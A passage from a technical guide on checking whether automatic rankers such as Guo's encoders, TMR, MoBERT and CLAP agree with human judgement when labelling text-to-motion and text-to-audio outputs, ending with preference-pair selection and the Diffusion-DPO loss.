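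The order changes for other generators. *Back to Raw Motion* collects results in which ReMoDiffuse has a much better FID than MLD with Guo's encoders (0.103 against 0.473) but a much worse one with the 67-value evaluator (0.883 against 0.431). The paper reports results from both evaluators to check that its own generator, RawMo, does well under either representation.

One of its ablations shows that a single evaluator can miss a drop in quality. RawMo's training includes a loss that pulls its predictions towards the caption in the embedding space of a frozen retrieval model, but only in the early, noisy steps of generation. Applying the loss at every step barely changed FID with Guo's encoders (0.032 before, 0.031 after), but raised FID with the 67-value evaluator from 0.028 to 0.049. A developer who had only the older Guo metric would have concluded that the change improved text matching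 without reducing quality.

The 67-value evaluator is the natural choice for ranking when a generator outputs only joint positions, but it can't detect a forearm or head twisted around its axis, because the twist leaves those positions unchanged. A developer who prefers the 263-value encoders can instead use the code that prepared the training data to recompute each candidate's redundant values from its joint positions.

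Some newer generators no longer use the HumanML3D format. *SeMoCo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts about 1,000 hours of motion to SOMA, a 77-joint skeleton convention, at 50 frames per second. It evaluates generators in two tracks. Guo's encoders score those that output HumanML3D-style motion, and TMR-SOMA, a version of TMR adapted to SeMoCo's training data and then frozen, scores those that output SOMA. The paper compares scores only within a track, which is sensible because the generator HY-Motion has a top-1 R-Precision on HumanML3D captions of 0.449 in the first track and, after conversion to SOMA, 0.647 in the second.

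Design decisions may not carry over between tracks either. Huang, Guo and colleagues trained their smaller generator with three different text encoders. Flan-T5 gave the worst FID of the three in the HumanML3D track and the best in the TMR-SOMA track. The two tests also used different captions, so the evaluators may not be the only cause of the reversal. All three versions had an FID above 6 in the HumanML3D track, where the older generator MoMask scores 0.32. This large gap suggests conversion from SOMA, or some other mismatch, affected the scores more than the choice of text encoder did.

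### Content

A ranker can fail on unfamiliar actions or wording even when it receives every value correctly. Captions average 12.4 words in HumanML3D, 8.5 in KIT-ML and 2.3 in BABEL, whose labels are often a single verb such as "sit".

Bensabath and colleagues measured the effect by training TMR on one dataset and testing it on another. They used the SMPL skeleton for all three datasets, which removed the format mismatch, and deleted any training motion that overlapped with a test set. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, again counting motions with nearly identical captions as correct. The test sets differ in size, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

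| Training data | Test: HumanML3D | Test: KIT-ML | Test: BABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanML3D | 11.6 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| KIT-ML | 2.8 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| BABEL | 1.7 | 9.6 | 23.3 |
| HumanML3D and KIT-ML | 11.7 | 24.2 | 20.4 |
| the same, with rewritten captions | 14.5 | 28.0 | 18.5 |
| all three | 10.0 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| all three, with rewritten captions | 12.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |

The model trained on HumanML3D does at least as well on KIT-ML as the model trained on KIT-ML itself, which has a fifth as many motions, but transfer from KIT-ML to HumanML3D fails. Dataset size can't fully explain this, because BABEL has the most training examples of the three and transfers worst. BABEL's results are also the least stable. Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by several points, and Bensabath and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the BABEL column.

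Joint training on HumanML3D and KIT-ML hardly changes top-1 accuracy on either dataset, but it raises the share of KIT-ML captions with a correct motion in the top ten from about 60% or 64% to 71%. Rewriting the captions helps more. Bensabath and colleagues used the language model Llama-2 to write up to 30 paraphrases of each caption and a short label in BABEL's style, and they sometimes trained on the average embedding of all versions.

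In a more stable test of the same idea, the model chooses one of 60 BABEL action labels for each motion. TMR trained on the original HumanML3D captions chose correctly 32.8% of the time. With rewritten captions it reached 40.1%, compared with 44.2% for a TMR trained on BABEL's own action labels. Rewriting closed almost two thirds of the gap without using any BABEL examples for training. Developers with short prompts could try something similar at ranking time, by expanding "sit" to "a person sits down" and averaging the scores of several phrasings.

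In *Joint-Dataset Learning and Cross-Consistent Regularization for Text-to-Motion Retrieval*, Messina, Sedmidubsky and colleagues (2024) also train on HumanML3D and KIT-ML together, because they consider each too small for a robust model. They add terms to the contrastive loss that compare texts with texts and motions with motions. These comparisons supplement the few matching pairs with more information about which items belong close together.

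Captions longer than those in the training data also cause trouble. In *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?*, Tan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a test called STRIDE, in which an evaluator must score a real motion's true caption above a wrong one. The wrong caption either belongs to a different motion or is the true caption with the action changed, the order of events reversed, or left and right swapped. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ran the test on HumanML3D and on SnapMoGen, a dataset with long captions. Each cell in the table gives the HumanML3D figure first and the SnapMoGen figure second.

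| Evaluator | Caption of another motion | Action changed | Order reversed | Left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's encoders | 94% / 75% | 86% / 56% | 62% / 54% | 46% / 51% |
| TMR | 96% / 79% | 89% / 64% | 70% / 51% | 73% / 62% |
| SnapMoGen's own evaluator | – / 99.8% | – / 84% | – / 97% | – / 73% |

On long captions, TMR distinguishes the correct order of events from the reverse no better than chance, while an evaluator trained on such captions almost always gets it right. SnapMoGen's motions also differ from HumanML3D's, so caption length is only part of the cause. The table also shows a weakness that isn't due to mismatch. Guo's encoders can't tell left from right even on the dataset they were trained on, so changing the data format or caption style won't fix the problem. Tan, Xia and colleagues report that models handle both event order and left and right substantially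 better when contrastive training includes captions with these details altered as negative examples.

Prompts can also request actions that no training set covers. *T2MBench* (2026) collects 1,025 prompts outside the usual training distribution and uses them to evaluate 14 generators, partly with a language model and partly with measures of physical quality. Most of the generators did poorly on fine-grained accuracy. Prompts like these usually have no recordings to test a ranker against.

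### Origin

High accuracy on real pairs does not show that a ranker can judge generated motions, as *RoleMotion* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inadvertently demonstrates. Peng, Huang and colleagues had six actors perform detailed written descriptions, and trained a new evaluator on the resulting 10,296 motions and their descriptions. To prove it reliable, they compared its retrieval accuracy on real pairs with that of Guo's architecture trained on the same data. The new evaluator picked the correct match from 256 options 80% of the time, compared with 51% for the older design.

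But the better evaluator also scores several generators above the actors. Real motions have a top-1 R-Precision of 0.802, while MDM reaches 0.809, StableMoFusion 0.846, MotionDiffuse 0.852 and a generator based on TMR 0.865. As with EasyTune's tuned generator, these generators are unlikely to match the text more closely than the actors did, because the actors had to repeat any take that departed from it. *MotionGPT3* (2025) also reports that generated motions outscore real ones with Guo's encoders, but concludes only that they come reasonably close to real motion under current evaluation.

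The most likely reason is that generators produce typical motions. A generator trained on many walks tends to output something near the average walk, and an encoder trained on the same walks places that average close to the word "walk". Real people limp, hesitate and turn their heads, so their walks tend to be further from the average. Peng and colleagues' results weakly support this explanation. The generators that outscored the actors produced almost the same motion each time for a given text, while MLD, whose outputs varied much more, scored only 0.709. However, MLD's motions also had worse FID, which alone could explain its low score.

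If the account is right, the ranker would tend to pick the blandest of several candidates that all follow the prompt. A generator trained on thousands of such preference labels would then learn to produce bland outputs.

### A procedure for checking

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most demanding. A failure early on makes the later results uninterpretable.

1. **Send known recordings through the whole pipeline.** Take real motions from the ranker's own test set, convert them to the generator's format and back, and score them with the code that will score the candidates. On HumanML3D, Guo's encoders should reproduce their usual top-1 R-Precision of 51%. A result near chance means that the values are scrambled. A result of 45% points to losses in conversion. It also helps to print a few numbers. An adult's pelvis should be somewhat under a metre high when standing, a walk should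 come out at 1 to 1.5 metres per second, and most normalised values should lie between −3 and 3. Watching the rendered motion is not enough, since the picture uses only 67 of the 263 values.

2. **Measure retrieval on real pairs that resemble the new data.** The developer should hold these pairs out of any training and use the same number of options as in step 1. With 320 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so small drops mean little. Mixed data need a separate figure for each source. In the TMR-SOMA track, Kimodo beats the larger generator of Huang, Guo and colleagues by 0.663 to 0.539 on motion-capture data, and loses by 0.308 to 0.724 on motions reconstructed from ordinary video. An overall average would hide that. If accuracy drops sharply on the new data, rewriting the prompts is the cheapest thing to try, and further training on the new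 pairs comes next.

3. **Run the damage test with several kinds of damage.** Useful ones include playing two actions in the opposite order, mirroring the body, freezing the figure before the last action, and making the feet slide. If the ranker scores the intact version higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so a hundred pairs can only reveal a strong sensitivity. Changes that ought not to matter deserve a test too. Noise in the redundant values should leave the ranking alone, and with Guo's encoders it does not.

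The damage test needs a control. An intact motion may outscore a damaged one because it looks more ordinary, whatever the prompt. Tan, Xia and colleagues faced the mirror image of this problem, since evaluators can favour one of two captions whatever the motion. They scored each pair of captions a second time with an unrelated motion and computed

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{bias}}{1-\text{bias}}$$

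Acc is the share of correct choices with the right motion, and bias is the share of choices that still pick the true caption when the motion is unrelated. A $\Delta$ of 0 means that the right motion did not help, and 1 means perfect accuracy. For reversed order on HumanML3D, Guo's encoders have an accuracy of 0.624 and a bias of 0.392, so $\Delta$ is 0.38. To adapt this to ranking, a developer can score the intact and the damaged motion against an unrelated prompt. If the intact motion wins just as often as with the right prompt, the ranker is not checking the order of events. When the damage is sliding feet, the intact motion should win just as often, because sliding is a fault under any prompt.

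4. **Compare the scores of real and generated motions for the same captions.** Suppose recordings average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and candidates average 0.71 with a deviation of 0.05. The candidates are then more uniform than real motion and closer to the ranker's idea of the caption, which is the pattern to expect from an origin mismatch. If candidates instead score far below recordings, either the generator is poor or the ranker reacts to traces that the generator leaves in its output.

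Many generators compress motion into codes and decode it again, which gives developers a way to tell these last two explanations apart. A developer can pass real recordings through this step and score the result. Huang, Guo and colleagues found that MoMask's codec moves the joints of HumanML3D motions by 32 millimetres on average, which normally leaves the action recognisable. If the scores still fall sharply, the ranker is responding to the codec's distortions. Conversion and paraphrasing don't fix this, so the developer has to train the ranker on generated motions as well or choose a different ranker.

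## Testing the ranker against human judgement

A ranker can pass every technical check and still prefer the wrong outputs, so developers also need to compare its choices with people's. They can measure agreement at two levels. Model-level agreement is how closely a metric's average scores rank generators as people do. Sample-level agreement is how closely a ranker's scores follow human judgements of individual outputs. Preference labelling needs sample-level agreement because each label compares two individual outputs, usually from the same generator.

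A metric can agree well with human judgement at the model level and still give many wrong preference labels, because averaging reduces errors that remain in the individual labels. Suppose a metric's score is a motion's true quality plus a random error, and the errors have three times the standard deviation of quality. The metric then picks the better of two random motions only about 60% of the time, so about four in ten of its preference labels are wrong. Averaging over 280 motions per generator shrinks the errors about 17-fold. If one generator's motions are better by half a standard deviation on average, the metric ranks the two generators correctly about 98% of the time, which would make it a good benchmark metric.

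### Motion metrics and human ratings

Voas and colleagues were the first to measure both kinds of agreement for text-to-motion generation. For each of 400 prompts from the HumanML3D test set, they collected the original recording and one motion from each of four generators (Guo's, TM2T, MotionDiffuse and MDM). They rendered the motions on a human figure in a lit room because naturalness is hard to judge from stick figures. Three crowd workers rated each motion, and each batch included five test motions that the researchers had already rated. The researchers discarded a batch if the worker's ratings differed from their own by more than one point on more than two of these five.

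Removing prompts with missing ratings left 1,400 motions for 280 prompts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 at chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.65 for naturalness.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the average ratings, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means agreement with people.

| Metric | Generators, faithfulness | Generators, naturalness | Single motions, faithfulness | Single motions, naturalness |
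|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Precision | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| Multimodal distance | 0.212 | 0.299 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
| FID | 0.714 | 0.269 | – | – |
| Root variance error | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.013 | −0.007 |
| Joint position error | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.245 |
| MoBERT, no ratings | 0.991 | 0.841 | 0.488 | 0.324 |
| MoBERT, fitted to ratings | 0.962 | 0.986 | 0.624 | 0.528 |

R-Precision ranks generators fairly well, but its correlation with human ratings of single motions is too small to distinguish from zero, even with 1,400 motions. This is partly because it scores each motion 0 or 1, but multimodal distance, which a ranker built from Guo's encoders would use as its score, has no detectable relation to those ratings either.

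The two coordinate errors compare a generated motion with the recording for the same prompt. The root error compares how much the pelvis moves about, and the joint error compares the positions of the other joints. Of the older metrics in the table, the root error is the best for ordering generators but useless for single motions. The joint error is the best of them for single motions, though its correlations of 0.21 and 0.25 are weak, and it is the worst for ordering generators. Neither error can be used on new prompts, which have no recording to compare with.

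The model-level correlations are less certain than they look because each is calculated from five points. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and R-Precision's does not. In a user study in *DiMo* (2026), raters ranked two generators and real motion in the opposite order to R-Precision.

MoBERT is Voas and colleagues' own metric. Unlike a retrieval model, it feeds the caption's words and 14-frame chunks of the motion into one transformer, which can relate particular words to particular moments. It was trained to predict whether a caption belongs to a motion, and its score is the predicted probability that it does.

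A second version adds a small regression model fitted to the human ratings. The researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the rated motions, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every motion. They describe splitting the data by motion, not by prompt or generator, so agreement with human ratings may be lower for a new generator.

Without ratings, MoBERT correlates more strongly with faithfulness (0.488) than with naturalness (0.324 in the table), and its correlation with naturalness may contain little separate information. The raters' scores for the two qualities correlated at 0.62, so a metric that measured only faithfulness could reach about 0.488 × 0.62 = 0.30 on naturalness, close to MoBERT's result.

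### CLAP and human listeners

Sound generation has similar evidence. *RELATE* (Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) asked listeners to rate from 0 to 10 how well recordings and clips from four generators matched their texts. To catch careless listeners, it mixed in clips with deliberately wrong texts and excluded anyone who rated these too highly.

*Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto et al., 2025) compared the human ratings with CLAPScore, the usual CLAP similarity between clip and text, on 2,405 audio-text pairs with about four ratings each. Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, was 0.280 for LAION's CLAP and 0.278 for Microsoft's. Kanamori and colleagues had found 0.351 and 0.181 on a smaller and more strictly screened part of the data, so these figures depend a good deal on the test set.

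Takano and colleagues then fine-tuned LAION's model on 1,925 rated pairs. Their loss pulls each pair's similarity towards its rating and gives poorly rated pairs less weight in the usual contrastive loss. The correlation rose from 0.280 to 0.457. In *SPO-CLAPScore*, Takano and Yoshida (2026) trained on 7,500 rated clips and reached 0.614 in a challenge where the baseline system scored 0.335. They also used a newer audio encoder and averaged the predictions of 18 models, so the additional ratings were not the only reason for the higher score.

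Agreement tends to be lower among clips from a single generator. LAION's original model had a correlation of 0.332 on clips from AudioLDM 2, but 0.178 on Tango and 0.144 on Tango 2. Tango 2 was trained on pairs that CLAP had labelled, which may have removed some of the differences that CLAP can detect, but Tango's correlation is almost as low without that training.

In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) ask an audio language model whether the clip contains the sound events in the text, instead of comparing embeddings. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the correlation on RELATE was 0.556, compared with 0.351 to 0.432 for five versions of CLAP. Asking the same model for a numerical rating gave only 0.397. A rating has few possible values and so produces many ties, which a probability mostly avoids.

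### From a correlation to correct labels

A developer who needs labels wants to know how often the ranker will pick the right one of two outputs. If scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation gives the answer. One first converts Spearman's correlation $\rho_s$ to a Pearson correlation $r$, and then finds the chance $P$ that ranker and people order a random pair the same way:

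$$r=2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho_s}{6}\right),\qquad P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $\rho_s=0.28$, $r$ is 0.292 and $P$ is 59%. Takano and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which provides a check. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so their value of 0.192 for LAION's CLAP implies agreement on 59.6% of pairs, ignoring ties.

Labels become more accurate when the developer keeps only the candidates with the highest and lowest scores. If those scores are $R$ standard deviations apart, the chance that people agree with the ranker is

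$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{rR}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r=0.292$ this is $\Phi(0.216R)$. The gap $R$ averages 2.06 among four candidates and 2.85 among eight. Averaging the formula over all possible gaps gives 67% for four candidates and 73% for eight.

| Spearman correlation | Random pair | Top and bottom of four | Top and bottom of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
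| 0.144 (LAION's CLAP, Tango 2 clips only) | 55% | 59% | 62% |
| 0.280 (LAION's CLAP, all clips) | 59% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.457 (after fine-tuning on ratings) | 66% | 77% | 85% |

Noise in the ratings makes these figures somewhat too low. Four listeners are too few to determine a clip's true average rating, so some of the ranker's apparent errors are actually the listeners' errors. But the effect is limited. Even if half of the variation in the average ratings were noise, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that the ranker agrees with the noise-free ratings on 64% of random pairs, instead of 59%.

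Mixing prompts is a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that a correlation across all prompts also holds among candidates for one prompt. If clips for "rain" usually get high ratings and high CLAP scores, while clips for a long sequence of sounds get low ones, the overall correlation rises, but CLAP is no better at choosing between two clips of rain. Kanamori and colleagues found lower ratings for longer texts and for texts with words such as "before" and "then". The overall correlation can also understate how well CLAP ranks clips for the same text. If CLAP scores all clips for one text too high, the overall correlation falls, but the ranking within that text is unaffected.

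The model also assumes that candidates are independent and vary as much as the rated clips did, but several attempts by one good generator will usually be more alike. Among clips rated above 5, the correlation for LAION's CLAP was only 0.162.

### Pairs from the same prompt

Counting how often a ranker picks the better output for the same prompt avoids most of these assumptions. Kuan and colleagues did this by arranging RELATE into pairs of clips for the same text. AQAScore chose the clip with the higher human rating in 77.6% of pairs, and the five versions of CLAP did so in 69.8% to 76.0%. All these figures overstate how well the rankers would do on pairs in general, because the test includes only pairs whose ratings differ by more than two points.

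AQAScore's lead over the best version of CLAP is much smaller in pairwise accuracy than in correlation, and the versions of CLAP rank in a different order. The version with the highest correlation, 0.432, chose correctly in 71.0% of pairs, while one with a correlation of 0.364 reached 76.0%. A developer who picked a ranker by its correlation could easily have picked a less accurate one.

Accuracy was also lower for prompts with more sounds. In pairs from Baton, a dataset in which people accepted or rejected generated clips, AQAScore was right 71.0% of the time for prompts with two sound events and 67.8% for prompts with three. The accuracy of the best version of CLAP fell from 69.0% to 61.9%.

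For motion, *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduced the dataset behind MotionCritic. Annotators saw four motions for the same text or action label and picked the most natural one. Each choice yielded three preference pairs, for a total of 52,563. MoBERT agreed with the annotators on 49.4% of test pairs from the generator MDM and 52.4% of those from another generator, FLAME. By the formula above, MoBERT's correlation of 0.528 with naturalness would imply about 68% agreement.

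The test was hard for MoBERT. The clips last only 2.5 seconds, MDM generated its motions from action labels rather than sentences, and annotators ignored whether the motions matched the text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well MoBERT judges faithfulness, but it shows that agreement with people on one dataset can disappear on another.

MotionCritic agreed with annotators on 85.1% of the MDM pairs and 81.4% of the FLAME pairs, although it had trained only on MDM. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and got the same result for MDM but only 67.7% for FLAME. The paper does not explain the difference. It probably used the same pairs, because its figures for several simpler metrics match the original ones. If the lower figure is right, MotionCritic is no better on an unfamiliar generator than a simple rule about contact between the body and the ground, which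 scored 69.8% on FLAME in the original test. The scorer introduced in *PP-Motion*, which also learns how far a physics simulator has to alter a motion to make it possible, reached 68.8% on FLAME.

### Errors that an average hides

A ranker can agree with people on 70% of pairs and still do no better than chance on pairs where the order of events decides the preference. For example, if order decides one pair in ten, a ranker that agrees with people on 50% of those pairs and 72% of the rest agrees on about 70% overall.

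Benchmark scores for generators have the same weakness. In *Spatial-Temporal Multi-Scale Quantization for Flexible Motion Generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the generator MoMask and measured a top-1 R-Precision of 0.504, close to the 0.511 of real motion. Yet MoMask struggled with prompts that called for the left and right legs to move one after the other, or for two T-poses in a row. The ranking of generators also depended on the metric. MoMask scored higher than Wang and colleagues' generator on R-Precision (0.504 to 0.483) but lower on TMR similarity (0.503 to 0.521).

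Targeted tests like STRIDE, which uses altered captions, can find these errors. *Chronologically Accurate Retrieval for Temporal Grounding of Motion-Language Models* (Fujiwara, Tanaka and Yu, 2024) used a language model to split captions into events, then shuffled the events. Of 4,380 test motions, 2,677 had more than one event. TMR scored the correct caption above the shuffled one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing its text encoder with larger language models barely helped.

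Adding shuffled captions to the training data as wrong answers raised accuracy to 93%. (Tango 2 applies a related idea to sound, generating some losing clips from prompts with reordered events.) But part of the gain came from wording. A caption often introduces "a person" and then uses "he", so a text that starts with "he" is probably shuffled, whatever the motion shows. When Fujiwara and colleagues replaced such cues with neutral words, their best model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.2%. A ranker cannot use this shortcut, because every candidate has the same prompt.

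It is therefore better to hold the text fixed and vary the output. CompA, a test for audio models, does this with pairs of captions such as "A woman laughs while a baby cries" and its reverse, each with a matching clip. In one version of the test, the model has to choose the right clip for both captions, so guessing succeeds about 25% of the time. Kuan and colleagues report the following success rates:

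| Scorer | Order of events | Which source makes which sound |
|---|---|---|
| Five versions of CLAP | 4.5–9.3% | 5.6–17.3% |
| CompA-CLAP, trained for such cases | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.0% | 37.1% |

The ordinary versions of CLAP do worse than guessing because they barely distinguish between the two captions. They therefore give the same clip the higher score for both, which is always wrong for one of them.

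This design would work well for motion. To test left and right, a developer can take a recording of someone raising the left arm and its mirror image, and have the ranker score both against "raises the left arm" and "raises the right arm". The ranker passes only if it picks the right motion for each prompt. The two motions are equally natural, so this test needs no separate control. Guo's encoders would probably do badly, since they also failed to distinguish left from right in captions. To test counts, the developer can use a recording of two jumps and one of three, with prompts that ask for each number. If the developer makes the second recording by repeating a jump, the first needs a similar cut, because the ranker may otherwise react to the join instead of the count.

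### A pilot with human raters

None of these results shows how well a given ranker will label a given generator's outputs. Voas and colleagues did not test TMR, and the four generators they used are now old. A pilot can measure this by comparing the ranker with human judgements on a few hundred pairs. Both outputs in a pair should come from the same prompt and from the generator that the developer wants to tune. Some pairs should be chosen at random, to measure the ranker in general, and others by the planned labelling rule, such as taking the top and bottom of four candidates.

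A test needs about 240 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ranker that agrees with people 59% of the time from one that guesses. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. These figures assume one pair per prompt, because a ranker tends to get several pairs from the same prompt all right or all wrong.

Raters should not know which output the ranker preferred, and its position on the screen should be random. *MixiMotion* (2026) hides the generators' names and the left-right order, and uses separate scales for text match and naturalness. *Think Before You Move* (2025) asks which motion in each pair looks more like a real person and which fits the text better. Separate answers help show where the ranker fails. A ranker with 75% agreement on text match and 50% on naturalness needs a second scorer for movement quality. The pilot also needs a question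 about overall preference, because choosing a single label can mean weighing a smooth motion that skips an action against a clumsy one that is complete.

Direct comparisons are usually safer than ratings, because people use scales differently. In an example from Takano and Yoshida, four listeners rated a clip 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the 0 pulled the average down to 6.75.

Raters also need to be able to call a tie. In the MotionCritic dataset, annotators could answer "all good" or "all bad", and did so for 2.3% of questions. Ties will probably be more common with two candidates than with four. Raters who are forced to choose between tied candidates pick at random, which lowers their agreement with each other and with the ranker. The developer should leave ties out of the accuracy figure but report how many there were, because the ranker will still label those pairs.

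A short training page and some pairs with an obvious answer help identify careless raters. It is better to exclude people for failing those pairs than for disagreeing with the majority, because removing dissenters makes human judgement look more consistent than it is. People are also the wrong judges for some uses. Zhao and colleagues show a pair in which the motion people preferred floats and slides in a physics simulator, which would matter for a robot.

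At least two people should judge every pair, because their agreement with each other is the practical ceiling for the ranker. To compare the two, one can calculate

$$\frac{A_{\text{ranker}}-50}{A_{\text{human}}-50}$$

where $A_{\text{ranker}}$ is the percentage of pairs on which the ranker agrees with a single rater, and $A_{\text{human}}$ is the percentage on which two raters agree. Suppose the ranker agrees with a rater on 62% of pairs. If two people agree on 65%, as in ImageReward, the ratio is 0.8, and the ranker is almost as reliable as one more annotator. If they agree on 90%, the ratio is 0.3. The ranker has to face single raters here and not the majority vote, which is less noisy and would make it look better.

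A ranker can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If two raters agree on 65% of pairs and their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, each is right about 77% of the time. A perfect ranker would then agree with each of them on about 77% of pairs.

The developer should break the results down by type of prompt and by the gap between the ranker's two scores. If the ranker's agreement with people does not rise as the gap widens, choosing pairs with large gaps will not produce better labels.

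## Turning ranked outputs into preference pairs

Once a ranker has sorted the candidates for a prompt, the developer must decide which to pair. In text-to-motion generation, this way of making training data began with MoDiPO, which *SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as the only earlier work to address the problem directly. In MoDiPO, Pappa and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing pairs and showed how much the choice affects the tuned generator.

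### The Pick-a-Move dataset

Pappa and colleagues built their preference dataset, Pick-a-Move, in four steps:

1. For each caption, the generators MLD and MDM produce $K$ motions each, which makes $N=2K$ candidates.
2. TMR or Guo's encoders score every candidate against the caption.
3. The scores put the candidates in order, from the best match to the worst.
4. A selection rule takes a winner from the upper part of the list and a loser from the lower part.

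A list of $N$ candidates contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for eight candidates and 66 for twelve. Pappa and colleagues expected having this many pairs to keep the generator's output varied. If one motion won every time, training might teach the generator to produce only that motion for the caption.

The size of the dataset is unclear. Han and colleagues leave the numbers of prompts and pairs blank in their table of motion preference datasets. Tan and colleagues note that MoDiPO does not specify $K$, which is typically between 2 and 6, and estimate that generating the candidates takes $121K$ times as long as one pass of MLD through all the captions in HumanML3D. Most of that time probably goes to MDM, because it removes noise from the full motion, while MLD removes noise from a short latent vector that a decoder turns into a motion in a single step.

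The difference also affected the tuning. Pappa and colleagues updated MLD's whole denoising network but only the last layers of MDM, to save computation. They kept MLD's decoder frozen, so tuning could not correct faults the decoder adds.

### One prompt with eight scores

Suppose one generator produces eight motions for "a person walks forward, then sits", and the ranker gives them these scores:

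0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.39

Pappa and colleagues compared two selection rules. The first takes the extremes, so the winner is always the motion with 0.84 and the loser the one with 0.39. The second cuts the list in half and draws the winner at random from the top four and the loser at random from the bottom four, which allows 16 different pairs. If the prompt comes up ten times in training, the generator trains on the same pair every time under the first rule, but on between seven and eight different pairs on average under the second, with a new draw each time.

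The second rule produces less reliable labels. It can pair the motion that scored 0.74 with the one that scored 0.71, although their scores are nearly equal. Under the normal model from the previous section, people would agree with LAION's CLAP on 73% of extreme pairs from eight candidates, but on only about 62% of pairs drawn from the two halves. The cut between the halves is also arbitrary. If a generator does well on a prompt, all eight motions may be good, but the rule still labels half of them as losers.

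Work on language models offers some guidance on whether the top or bottom of the ranking matters more. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), even when preferences are clear, the DPO loss does not directly make very good responses more likely if the pairs contain none. This favours using the best available candidate as the winner. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also uses the best of all samples as the winner but avoids the very worst as the loser, because losers worked best at about two standard deviations below the mean score. In practice, it uses the lowest-scoring of five randomly chosen samples as the loser.

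The table applies the three rules to the eight scores.

| Rule | Possible pairs | Winner's average score | Loser's average score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Random draws from the two halves | 16 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Best against the lowest of five random candidates | 4 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

With so few candidates, there is little danger that the loser is too poor to be useful. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of eight lies on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of a hundred lies 2.5 below it, so the problem arises mainly for developers who generate many candidates per prompt. (The lowest of five lies only 1.2 below, so the practical rule in *Finding the Sweet Spot* is milder than its own finding recommends, at least for normal scores.)

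Pappa and colleagues also tried replacing the winner with the caption's real recording, with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5, to limit overfitting and keep the generator from learning the faults of generated motions. The recording is treated as the winner regardless of how the ranker would score it. Generated motions can outscore real ones, as the RoleMotion results showed, so the resulting preference can contradict the ranker's scores.

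Suppose the recording for this prompt scores 0.62, and two of the four possible losers score higher, at 0.71 and 0.66. Half of the pairs that contain the recording then go against the ranker's order. If the recording is used with a probability of 0.25, that is one draw in eight, and at 0.5 it is one in four. These pairs might still be useful, since they can teach the generator about natural movement that the ranker does not measure, but they weaken the signal about matching the text.

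### The DPO loss for diffusion models

Diffusion models cannot compute the probabilities in the standard DPO loss, because they would have to cover every sequence of denoising steps that could produce an output. Diffusion-DPO, which Pappa and colleagues adapted from image generation, compares denoising errors instead.

To train a diffusion model, one mixes a clean motion $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

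$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the motion plus 0.6 times the noise. (For MLD, $x_0$ is the latent vector.) The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the caption $c$ and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its error is

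$$e_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Each denoising step is a normal distribution, and the logarithm of a normal density falls in proportion to the squared error. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, use this to replace each log-ratio in the DPO loss with a difference between the errors of the reference model and the tuned model. With the constants absorbed into $\beta$, the loss becomes

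$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w))-(e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l))\big]\Big)\right]$$

The average runs over preference pairs, noise levels and random noise. The first difference is negative if the tuned generator denoises the winner better than the reference model does. The second is positive if it denoises the loser worse than the reference model does, and both changes reduce the loss.

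But the loss depends only on the gap between the two differences. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.20 on both motions, and $\beta$ is 10.

| | Error on winner | Error on loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Winner improves, loser gets worse | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both get worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

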